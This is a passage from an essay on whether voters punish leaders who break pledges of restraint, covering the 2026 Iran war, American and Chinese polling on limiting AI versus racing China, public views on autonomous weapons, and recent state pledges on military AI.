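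People had other reasons to object. Ramsay and Gallagher found that majorities denied that Iran had posed an imminent threat, doubted that Trump had a clear plan and expected a long conflict. These complaints appeared within days, before the economic damage was clear, so petrol prices cannot explain all the opposition. They may also explain why only a quarter of the public accepted the excuse that circumstances had changed. Unlike the president in the 2014 experiment, Trump had to persuade the public of that change, even though he had claimed the previous summer that American bombs had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme.

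The Republicans lost control of Congress in November 2026. *Why Republicans Lost the 2026 Midterms* (Geraghty, 2026) reports a large exit poll in which 34 percent of voters called the war with Iran crucial to their vote and another 40 percent called it a major factor. Sixty-three percent thought attacking Iran had been the wrong decision. But when asked for the most important issue facing the country, 39 percent chose the economy and 4 percent chose foreign policy. CBS News (2026) attributed the Democrats' gains to economic frustration, and *Here's What a Review of 50 Midterm Polls Reveals* (Bolt, 2026) also blamed the economy more than the war. The two are hard to separate, since the war had raised energy prices.

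None of the exit-poll questions that Geraghty describes mentions the promise. A pollster could easily have isolated its effect by reminding half the sample of the victory speech before asking about approval. Without such a comparison, a vote against the war could equally have been a vote against the broken promise, the casualties or the price of petrol.

In the election, voters also punished people who had not made the promise. The constitution bars Trump from a third term, so voters could punish only his party. His vice president, JD Vance, blamed the war for the defeat, while Trump said he would "do it again", according to ABC News' *Vance blames Iran war for Republicans' midterms defeat* (2026). A pledge restrains a leader only if the leader minds the punishment, and a president in a final term may mind it less than colleagues who still have to win elections.

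### Why real cases mislead

Real leaders, unlike the presidents in an experiment, choose whether to break a promise, and they are most likely to break one when they expect to go unpunished.

Suppose that breaking a pledge of restraint always lowers a leader's approval by 12 points. Suppose also that, apart from this penalty, the effect on approval of acting rather than holding back varies evenly across many crises, from a loss of 30 points to a gain of 30. Leaders who care only about approval will break the pledge only when acting would gain them more than 12 points. The gain in those cases averages 21 points, so after the penalty these leaders are on average 9 points more popular than if they had kept the pledge. A historian who studied every broken pledge would find that leaders gained from all of them, and might well conclude, wrongly, that voters do not care about promises.

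The pledges would still have had a large effect. The penalty stops leaders in two-fifths of the cases in which they would otherwise have acted, those where the public prefers action by less than 12 points. These cases leave little trace in the record because nothing happened.

Governments seem to have left the landmine treaty when it was politically safe to do so. Nearly every political party wanted to leave, so the lack of punishment is unsurprising whether or not Finns and Poles care about consistency. Kennedy waited until the Soviet Union had given him an excuse. Trump, more unusually, started the Iran war when most of the public opposed it. He is therefore less likely to have chosen his moment for its popularity, but the case is distorted in another way, because a leader who starts an unpopular war may be one whom voters have little power to restrain.

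Leaders choose which promises to make as well as which to break. They tend to promise what they expect to want later or what is popular at the time, so they seldom make the pledges that would be most painful to keep.

The other difficulty is that circumstances had also changed by the time governments abandoned these promises. The Soviet Union had already resumed nuclear testing when Kennedy did, and the Baltic states left the mine ban after Russia invaded Ukraine. Nobody can observe how voters would have judged the same decisions if the governments had promised nothing.

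Comparing different wars is a poor way to measure the penalty for a broken promise. The Inquirer points out that the Iran war took two months to become as unpopular as the Iraq war was in 2006, three years after it began, although 13 American service members had died in the Iran war and more than 2,400 in Iraq. A broken promise might explain the gap, but so might any of several other differences between the wars. The Iraq war followed the attacks of September 2001, and George W. Bush spent months arguing for it and obtained a vote in Congress.

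### Do real publics punish inconsistency?

Snyder and Borghard gave four reasons why they had found so little sign of audience costs in real crises. Most threats are vague, and the public cares more about policy than about whether leaders keep their word. People also care about their country's honour whether or not the leader has made a threat, so the threat adds little. Finally, the authoritarian governments that democracies threaten do not seem to reason about domestic punishment as the theory requires.

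Their point about vagueness may apply less to promises of restraint. Prudent leaders avoid unambiguous threats because they may have to fight within weeks. Candidates promise peace freely, as Trump did, because the promise is pleasant to make and they may never have to act on it. Their point about policy applies more strongly to restraint pledges, because a leader who breaks one has taken an action that the public can judge directly. Their argument predicts the close match between opinion of the Iran war and opinion of the broken pledge.

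The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012), a study of about a dozen crises between great powers. Slantchev, a political scientist who wrote a reply, divides Trachtenberg's argument into three claims: democratic leaders could use audience costs to commit themselves but prefer to avoid statements that would bind them, their opponents ignore such commitments when leaders do make them, and other factors better explain how crises end.

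Slantchev objects that the first claim does not count against the theory, which does not itself say that democracies can generate these costs more easily. The finding that leaders avoid committing themselves can also support the theory, since they would have no reason to be careful if breaking their word carried no penalty. Caution about restraint pledges fits this reading. Eisenhower suspended tests for a year at a time, and the United States, Britain and France have never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. Trump's denial that he had promised anything also fits, since a president who thought voters did not care about inconsistency could have said that he had changed his mind.

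This reply makes the theory hard to disprove, since leaders who keep their promises, leaders who break them without harm and leaders who refuse to make them would all count as support. Leaders may also avoid firm commitments for ordinary reasons, such as wanting to keep their options open against a rival.

Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, share the critics' doubts about the theory but not their confidence in the evidence. They argue that case studies, though often good at showing how a cause produces its effect, are much less good at showing this for audience costs than Trachtenberg believed. The difficulty in the 12-point example is one reason. A leader who keeps a promise because breaking it would be unpopular may never record that motive, and may prefer to record a nobler one.

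One way round this is to infer the costs from behaviour. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* fits a mathematical model of crises to the record of international disputes and estimates how large each country's audience costs would have to be for its conduct to make sense. The results suggest that a free press, the rules for removing a leader and a history of rivalry all affect the cost. Larger costs make a country more willing to start disputes, because its threats are more believable, but would produce more peace overall by discouraging others from challenging it. The estimates depend on the model being roughly right, and they concern threats rather than promises of restraint. A similar study of restraint would need a record of the times a government could have broken a pledge but didn't, and these rarely become crises that researchers would think to count.

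## Public opinion on limiting AI while a rival may not

Americans' views of Donald Trump's broken promise not to start a war closely matched their views of the war itself. If voters judge AI pledges the same way, a pledge will restrain a leader only while voters want AI limited, and they may stop wanting that if China does not limit its own. In polls from 2025 and 2026, large majorities of Americans favoured limits on AI, but most also wanted their country to lead the world in it.

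### Is AI moving too fast?

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026. The table gives the share of respondents who chose each answer.

| Pollster | Dates | Sample | Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% | 64% | 54% |
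| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Companies should stop or slow down | 55% | 68% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Companies should stop or slow down until their systems' safety can be evaluated | 77% | not published | not published |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 82% | 59% |

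CBS News and Quinnipiac polled about a week apart, but their results differ by 22 points. Quinnipiac's question gave a reason for slowing down and a point at which development could speed up again. The CBS question gave neither, and 37 percent of its respondents wanted to keep the current pace, compared with 14 percent of Quinnipiac's. Some people apparently support a slowdown only if it has a purpose and an end.

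None of the five questions mentioned China, which was Trump's main reason for rejecting a slowdown that September. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters. AP-NORC asked about China separately, in a list of possible government priorities. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half thought the same of competing with China. But respondents could call both important, so the poll does not show which they would give up.

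### How much Americans want to lead

Competition with China looks more important in polls that ask directly about leadership. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race*, a survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026, 43 percent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, while 22 percent said it was not too or not at all important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important (54 against 34 percent), and people aged 65 and over were more than twice as likely to do so as those under 30.

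The research institute RAND seems to have found much stronger feelings. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes a spring 2025 survey in which 2,000 adults rated the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 to 10. Seventy-two percent gave it at least a 6, and 37 percent gave it a 10. RAND paid for the survey from its own income and donations.

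The two surveys produced similar results when comparable answers are counted. Pew's 43 percent excludes another 34 percent who called American leadership "somewhat" important. Together, they total 77 percent, close to the 72 percent who gave a rating above the middle of RAND's scale.

Respondents can call leadership important without having to give anything up for it, and many who do so also want other countries to help oversee AI. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, used the same RAND survey to ask which of six arrangements, including the US government, a private company and no oversight, people would trust most to manage the most powerful systems. Although respondents had rated American dominance as very important, they preferred multinational and public-private partnerships.

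RAND also found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. This suggests that many Americans want to lead because they see AI as an opportunity. If so, a Chinese promise to hold back would not fully reconcile them to American restraint, because they would still give up the benefits they expected from AI.

### When the question names the price

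The polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters from 3 to 7 April 2026 and found that a majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if that meant potentially ceding the lead to China. Republicans were less keen on rules than other voters, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. Swartz reports the results in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* without naming an outside sponsor.

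In the same firm's March 2025 survey of 2,299 registered voters, most respondents preferred stricter rules at home even if these made American companies less competitive, and most also wanted to maintain the American lead and slow China's progress. The two aims are compatible if the government regulates companies at home and keeps advanced technology out of Chinese hands. In a 2024 poll of 1,040 Americans by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that studies public opinion on AI, 63 percent wanted to make it illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China, according to TIME.

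Change Research's other recent survey, of 1,741 registered voters in February 2026, helps explain why so many would risk the lead in AI. Seventy percent expected AI to make their lives somewhat or very different within five years, and of those, 43 percent expected the change to be negative and 25 percent positive. People who expect AI to make their lives worse have less reason to mind if another country develops it faster, unless they fear what that country will do with it.

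The choice between rules and the lead also assumes that the United States is ahead. In the Pew survey, 36 percent of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI, 12 percent thought the United States was, and a third were unsure. A voter who believes that China is already ahead may think that stricter rules risk little, or that they risk too much. The April question also didn't specify how far behind the United States might fall or what China would do with its advantage. Nobody seems to have varied how much the United States would lose by restraining AI, as Tingley and Tomz varied the cost of the Paris climate pledge.

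Jones (2026) reports a less demanding comparison in the Semafor article *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*. More people supported AI guardrails and copyright protection than agreed that it is important for America to lead China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members' work AI threatens, paid for the poll. People rated each idea separately, which shows which is more popular, whereas Change Research asked them to accept a possible loss.

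Poll results can depend even more on which alternatives are offered than on whether China is mentioned. For the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies on 10 and 11 June 2026. One policy would temporarily ban systems more powerful than today's, until research proved them safe.

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
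| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Temporary ban or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |

Support for the same ban was 42 points lower when voters could choose safety standards instead. This is a reason to be cautious about polls that offer only a pause. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a survey in which just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove their systems safe. Many of them might have preferred mandatory standards. If so, a leader who had promised a pause could replace it with standards and keep most voters content, but a rival that had relied on the pause would lose what it was promised.

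### An older poll that mentioned China halfway through

Politicians who oppose a pledge will probably bring up China. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project associated with former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich, tested how this affects opinion in a poll taken after the White House published its "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in 2022. At first, 66 percent of Americans preferred to limit rapid AI development and 19 percent preferred to allow it. After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader, 50 percent still preferred limits and 33 percent wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible.

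The lead for limits shrank from 47 points to 17. America's New Majority Project asked the same people the question twice and gave them an argument for only one side in between, and some may have taken the repetition as an invitation to reconsider. Even so, the argument did not produce a majority for speed. The poll was taken when far fewer people had used AI or heard its developers call for a slowdown, so the sizes of these shifts are a poor guide to opinion in 2026.

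In the same poll, 74 percent of respondents did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI. Most of the Americans who opposed a nuclear test ban in the early 1960s said they did so because the Russians would break it. Voters who expect a rival to cheat may think that only their own country will keep a mutual promise.

### If other countries build the weapons first

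The polls on civilian AI do not specify whether China would also hold back, so a respondent who preferred strict rules at the risk of falling behind may have imagined either case. A Gallup survey on AI weapons came closer to separating the two. Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults between 25 April and 5 May 2025, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons* (2025). Its partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with American technological competitiveness.

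Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, report a Gallup survey in which 48 percent of respondents opposed US development of autonomous weapons that use AI and 39 percent supported it. When asked what the United States should do if other countries developed them first, 53 percent supported development and 32 percent opposed it. Strong support also rose, by 13 points to 25 percent.

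Gallup also reports that most Americans in the same survey wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed. People evidently worry less about falling behind in a commercial technology than about facing an enemy with weapons their own forces lack.

*AI on the Battlefield* gives firmer evidence that foreign weapons programmes cause this change. In its survey experiment, some of the 2,500 American respondents learned that other countries were already developing lethal autonomous weapons. This raised support for such weapons whether the countries were rivals or allies. Fear cannot be the whole explanation, because an ally's weapons are no threat. Some respondents may have concluded that the weapons must be useful, or that a country could hardly be blamed for having weapons its allies have.

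The information did not change respondents' support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. People who want their own country to keep up can still want every country to hold back, which may be why a treaty is so much more popular than restraint by one country.

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked about such a treaty after giving respondents a briefing and arguments for and against it, all reviewed by experts on each side. One opposing argument was that limits on the United States and its allies could give an advantage to enemies who decided to use the weapons. Between 60 and 64 percent of respondents found the opposing arguments convincing, compared with 74 to 81 percent for the supporting ones.

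In the end, 74 percent of the 1,202 adults surveyed between 30 July and 7 August 2025 wanted the United States to work for a treaty banning the development of lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. Republicans and Democrats differed by only 2 points, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Support was 81 percent in March 2024. If the earlier sample was about as large, chance alone would rarely produce a 7-point fall, but two surveys are not enough to tell whether the decline will continue or what caused it.

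A comparison with the Gallup survey suggests how much this support depends on other countries' restraint. If 74 percent of Americans favour a treaty and 53 percent would build the weapons once other countries had, at least 27 percent must want a ban that binds everyone but reject restraint by the United States alone. The comparison is rough because the two surveys questioned different people and only one presented arguments.

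### Research without deployment

Many Americans support a narrower restraint than a ban on development. In a Morning Consult survey of 1,976 American adults, 49 percent wanted the United States to research AI-controlled weapons but not deploy them, 21 percent wanted it to develop and deploy them, and 13 percent opposed any research (*Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance*, 2026). Morning Consult conducted the survey on 25 February 2026 for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, while the AI company Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military uses of its models.

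Seventy-one percent also agreed that the country should research and develop the weapons to understand them and to defend against enemies who might use them, even if it chose not to deploy them. The statement gave respondents two reasons to agree and none to disagree, so actual support is probably lower. But the popularity of research without deployment complicates any promise of restraint, because a rival would find it hard to tell a government that was only studying a weapon from one preparing to use it. Voters could believe their leader had kept the promise while the rival believed it was being deceived.

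Many people had not yet thought much about the subject. Fifty-six percent had heard little or nothing about the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Chaudoin's trade experiment suggests that they may mind a broken AI pledge more now than after they take sides.

### What changes minds about military AI

In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) studied what kinds of people support military AI. For the study, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Taiwan and Germany, in January 2026. Respondents rated six uses on a scale of 1 to 7. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

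The autonomous defence system was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, at 3.89. Most people seem uneasy about machines that kill on their own, but don't seem to reject them outright. Describing the system as defensive may have made it more acceptable.

People who saw more benefits in AI generally were much more favourable to its military use. Each extra point in their rating of AI's benefits went with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 for each extra point of hawkishness about using force. Moral objection to letting machines decide who lives and dies was almost unrelated to support for the six uses as a whole, though it predicted opposition to the autonomous defence system.

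Surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of military AI. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them think AI is dangerous, expect other states to use it anyway, and conclude that their own armed forces need it too. Others may regard AI as powerful, for good and ill. The survey cannot separate these explanations because it measured attitudes only once and did not change what anyone believed about other states. But if the first explanation is right, warnings about AI would raise support for both a safety treaty and military programmes.

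Experiments have found that support for autonomous weapons falls when people are told the weapons might misidentify their targets. Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues gave this information to some respondents in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, and also varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, the information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, while the type of enemy had no significant effect. The experiment did not vary whether the enemy also had such weapons.

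*Algorithmic Aversion* reports an earlier experiment with 999 Americans, in which attitudes depended strongly on whether people thought autonomous weapons made more errors than weapons under human control. In the Morning Consult survey, three-quarters of Americans said that AI was not yet reliable enough to make life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. Some of them might change their minds if autonomous weapons became more accurate than soldiers, and a pledge not to use the weapons would then lose some supporters even if no rival had done anything.

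Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed*, argue that the stability of people's attitudes depends on their moral conviction and on whether they object to autonomous weapons themselves or to the likely results. Falling error rates give someone worried about civilian deaths a reason to reconsider, but not someone who thinks it wrong for any machine to choose whom to kill. In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons*, Horowitz (2016) defended his earlier experiment against the criticism that it left out the weapons' failures, and maintained that support rises when the public sees the weapons as necessary. A leader who wanted to abandon a pledge would presumably describe them as necessary.

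### What Chinese respondents think

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,036 in China. Chinese respondents were among the strongest supporters of regulating AI, along with the British and Americans.

Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a conjoint experiment in which people chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Across all seven countries, people were 12 points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. In China the difference was in the same direction but narrowly missed statistical significance.

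In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven countries, Chinese respondents preferred national to international regulation, Americans had no clear preference, and people in the other five preferred international rules. The publics of the two leading AI powers were therefore the least attracted to rules that would bind both, even though Americans strongly favoured a treaty described in the Maryland survey. That survey covered only weapons, and respondents across Lundgren and Tallberg's seven countries also favoured international rules more for warfare than for the workplace or policing.

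On military AI, the Chinese public seems more permissive. Rosendorf and colleagues found more support for autonomous weapons in China than in the other three countries. Support for military AI was also higher in China and Taiwan than in the European countries that Jungherr and colleagues surveyed, and it differed less between lethal and non-lethal uses. But differences between the nine countries accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in support, and the rest was among people within each country.

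Chinese respondents may also hesitate to contradict official policy in a survey, so their answers could partly reflect the government's position. None of these studies measured how they would judge a Chinese leader who broke a promise of restraint. The closest evidence is the trade war study, in which the Chinese public wanted its government to reciprocate an American tariff cut.

### Wanting limits and punishing a leader who drops them

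A citizen can favour limits on AI and still vote for a leader who abandons them, because other issues matter more or the alternative seems no better. The American elections of 2026 were a partial test because Trump had openly rejected a slowdown that most of the public appeared to want. In the AP-NORC poll that September, 67 percent disapproved of his handling of AI and 31 percent approved.

Much of that disapproval may have had little to do with AI. Trump's average approval on all issues had been about 36 percent in mid-August, only 5 points higher than his rating on AI, though the two figures come from different polls. He had also made no promise to slow down, so the disapproval could not have been a response to his breaking one.

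His position seems to have done his party little harm. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats to do a better job on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans, and 39 percent trusted neither. A New York Times/Siena poll even gave the Republicans a small advantage on the issue, according to *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026). Voters who want slower development can hardly punish one party for opposing it if they don't believe the other would deliver it.

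*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study in which over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. That much opposition could influence an election, but only if voters link the issue to particular candidates and care about it more than concerns such as the economy, which dominated the midterms.

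No published experiment appears to have measured how voters treat a leader who breaks a promise to limit AI. The design that Levy and colleagues used for promises to stay out of a war would work if it also included a president who had promised nothing and varied whether China held back. Comparing the eight resulting versions of the story would show how much voters dislike a broken AI pledge and whether they stop caring about it when China goes ahead first.

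Until someone runs that experiment, the Gallup figures on weapons allow a rough estimate. It assumes that everyone who supports American development of AI weapons would approve of a leader who develops them, and that everyone who opposes it would approve of one who holds back. It also assumes that breaking a pledge not to develop them would lower a leader's approval by 12 points, as breaking a promise to stay out of a war did in 2014. When the question does not mention other countries, restraint leads by 9 points, so a leader who kept the pledge would be 21 points more popular than one who broke it (12 + 9). If other countries had developed the weapons first, development would lead by 21 points, so the leader who kept the pledge would be 9 points less popular (12 − 21).

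On these assumptions, voters would reward a leader for keeping the pledge while other countries also held back, and for breaking it once those countries no longer did. Keeping it would then be more popular only if the penalty for breaking it exceeded 21 points, and the penalty may well be smaller than 12, since the 2021 replication found none. Voters might be more likely to support keeping a pledge to regulate civilian AI strictly. In the Change Research survey, most voters wanted stricter rules even at the risk of losing the lead to China, so keeping such a pledge could be more popular than breaking it even if voters did not penalize broken promises.

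## State pledges on AI and the price of breaking them

Governments' promises about AI mostly concern how they will use it, especially in their armed forces. The wording is often loose enough for a leader to change course without obviously breaking them. The United States and China have not promised each other any of the bans, pauses or strict rules for AI that pollsters have asked Americans about.

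The table gives a rough judgement of four pledges on the factors that seemed to matter in the experiments on war, torture and nuclear weapons.

| Pledge | What it rules out | Could voters see a breach? | Does it depend on the other side? | Could new information excuse dropping it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-led declaration on military AI, 2023 | No weapon or use outright | Hardly ever | No | A leader would barely need an excuse |
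| Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Leaving the decision to use them to AI | Probably not in time | Not in its wording | With difficulty |
| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | Major military operations with no human involved | Only after a leak or an accident | Probably | Fairly easily |
| Manchester Compact, proposed in 2026 | Nothing yet | Perhaps, through outside experts | Yes, in practice | Easily, if a major power stays out |

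### The 2023 declaration on military AI

The United States developed a political declaration on military AI, which governments first presented at a summit in The Hague in February 2023. By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed it, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) contains the full text and a commentary. Steene, a Pentagon official, helped develop the declaration.

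The declaration lists ten measures that states "should" take. These include having senior officials oversee the most consequential systems, testing systems rigorously, and making sure armed forces can switch off any system that behaves in unintended ways. The endorsing states say they "will" implement these measures and release "appropriate information" about their progress. But the declaration is not legally binding and bans no weapons, and one of its stated goals is to preserve states' ability to develop and use military AI.

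Voters would have trouble recognising a breach. Under one of the declaration's measures, a state's own defence staff should be able to audit the design of its systems, but Steene and Jenks explain that the state need not let anyone else do so. If a poorly tested system killed civilians, the government could say that its testing had been "appropriate". The declaration also lacks the precise rules and outside enforcement that mattered to respondents in Wallace's work on torture.

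### What Washington and Beijing have said

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a more specific statement when they met in Lima in November 2024, which covered a single decision and set no conditions. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

A government could still break the promise secretly by programming its forces to retaliate automatically, because nuclear command systems are among a state's most closely guarded secrets. But leaders have little reason to do so, since few would want to hand that decision to a machine. The best excuse would be that enemy missiles had become too fast for people to respond in time. The promise is therefore fairly easy to keep, which makes it weak evidence of whether either government would keep a harder one.

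Donald Trump and Xi went less far in September 2026. China's list of results from their Washington summit includes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (China Military, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026). Neither limits what a government may build or use. The same list records that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons, which shows that the two governments can state a pledge of restraint clearly when another country has made it.

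Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Before the talks, Trump said of AI that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and that China took the same position (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). A voter who believed him would not have expected restraint.

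Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced what sounded like a real pledge. He told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed "that humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Later in the interview, he said that no major military operation should be launched without a human involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports these remarks.

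Bessent's versions differ in scope. A rule about any military decision would cover a drone that picks its own target. Under a rule only about launching major operations, a general could approve a campaign and then let software choose the targets.

China's state news agency, Xinhua, did not mention any agreement about military decisions in its account of the meeting. In that account, reproduced by Xiong (2026) in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control, and Trump called for more cooperation in farm products, energy and "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI. Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Udinmwen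 (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work.

Leaders face audience costs only when they break a public promise that voters can attribute to them. Here a cabinet member reported a private conversation, so Trump could deny having promised anything, as he did over the war with Iran. He could also cite secret intelligence that China had automated its own forces. Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the understanding, but he presented it as mutual, and many Americans would probably no longer feel bound by it if China broke it first.

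### The proposed Manchester Compact

Britain wants a wider agreement. On 30 November 2026, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that countries should unite behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. He hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

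- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Governments and the public learn about the risks, and developers report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

These are aims for a negotiation, so no government can break them yet. The guardrail on independent experts could do the most to make a later pledge believable, because someone other than the government could notice a breach. But the experts would check companies, so they might miss a dangerous system that a government built in secret, unless the final text also covered state projects.

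The British plan also depends on other countries. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. If either refused, a British leader could drop the commitment and blame that country.

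### When breaking the promise would pay

Patell and Guest consider a much more demanding promise than any of these. They imagine that the United States is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI, which would let it get its way in every important contest with other states and keep that position indefinitely. A rival that feared for its survival might attack before this happened. To prevent such an attack, the United States could promise not to use its advantage to threaten other countries' survival. It could still build powerful AI under this promise, but would have to limit how it used it.

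Their model shows what such a promise would have to achieve. In the model, the American government is either restrained, and gains nothing from dominating its rival, or aggressive, and gains *V*. The rival doesn't know which. The government first makes a public promise, and will lose *m* if it breaks it. The rival then decides whether to start a preventive war, which would hurt both sides. If the rival doesn't attack, the United States gains its advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

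An aggressive government that exploits its advantage gets *V* − *m*, where *V* is the value of domination and *m* is the penalty from angry voters. One that keeps its promise gets zero, so the government keeps its promise only if *m* is at least as large as *V*. If *V* is 100 and *m* is 12, the government gains 88 by breaking its promise, and its rival can work this out in advance.

Making the promise doesn't reveal the government's intentions either. An aggressive government also wants to avoid a preventive war, so it makes the same promise as a restrained one and waits. In the model, the promise reveals intentions only if the penalty for breaking it is even larger than *V* and an aggressive government would rather fight early than leave its advantage unused. Spending money up front to prove good intentions works no better, because an aggressive government has more to gain from being left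 alone and will spend the money too.

Patell and Guest expect *m* to be much smaller than *V*, partly because they doubt that American voters would punish a profitable breach of a promise to an adversary. Foreign governments usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, but a state with overwhelming power might no longer need their cooperation. If AI brought enormous economic growth, a penalty that looks severe today could also become trivial.

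A president may sincerely promise restraint, but a successor may want something else, and the same president may become more ambitious once domination is within reach. No official has ever held that much power, so a rival has no record from which to predict how anyone would use it. To reassure the rival, a promise has to bind whoever is in office when the advantage arrives.

The claim about voters is the least certain part of the argument. In the trade war study, Americans approved less when their own government failed to return a tariff cut than when China failed to return one, so some voters evidently care about fair dealing with a rival. But *V* might be so large that the argument would hold even if all voters cared about it.

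The argument is also weaker for more modest pledges. If a general could approve a major operation in a few minutes, a president gains little by letting software launch it unsupervised, so a small penalty might be enough to deter a breach. But voters might never hear of the breach.

A promise could also help without being fully believable, because a real rival would be unsure about several things. Suppose it sees a 60 percent chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 60 percent chance that, if so, the United States would be the one to get it, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then abuse it. The overall chance of disaster is about 22 percent (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). If losing its independence would be five times as bad as a preventive war, the rival attacks when that chance exceeds 20 percent. A promise that lowered only the last figure, from 60 to 50 percent, would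 reduce the overall chance to 18 percent and prevent the war. Even a modest audience cost might lower it that much, by restraining future leaders who had only a little to gain from breaking the promise. Patell and Guest think a rival is more likely to be uncertain in this way than convinced of the worst, so they consider restraint worth pursuing.

They also suggest ways to increase the penalty for breaking a promise. Congress could require the president to consult it before using force, which would give opponents a chance to object publicly. The requirement would need careful wording, because an attack carried out by AI could involve no soldiers and end within hours. A 2014 bill, which never became law, would not have covered such an attack because it applied to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week.

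Covert action is even harder for voters to punish. The president must normally notify the congressional intelligence committees, but exceptions allow the White House to tell only a few leading members of Congress, and this restriction may last indefinitely. Patell and Guest propose narrowing these exceptions. Even then, the public might not learn about an operation until it was over.

### Putting a deposit at risk

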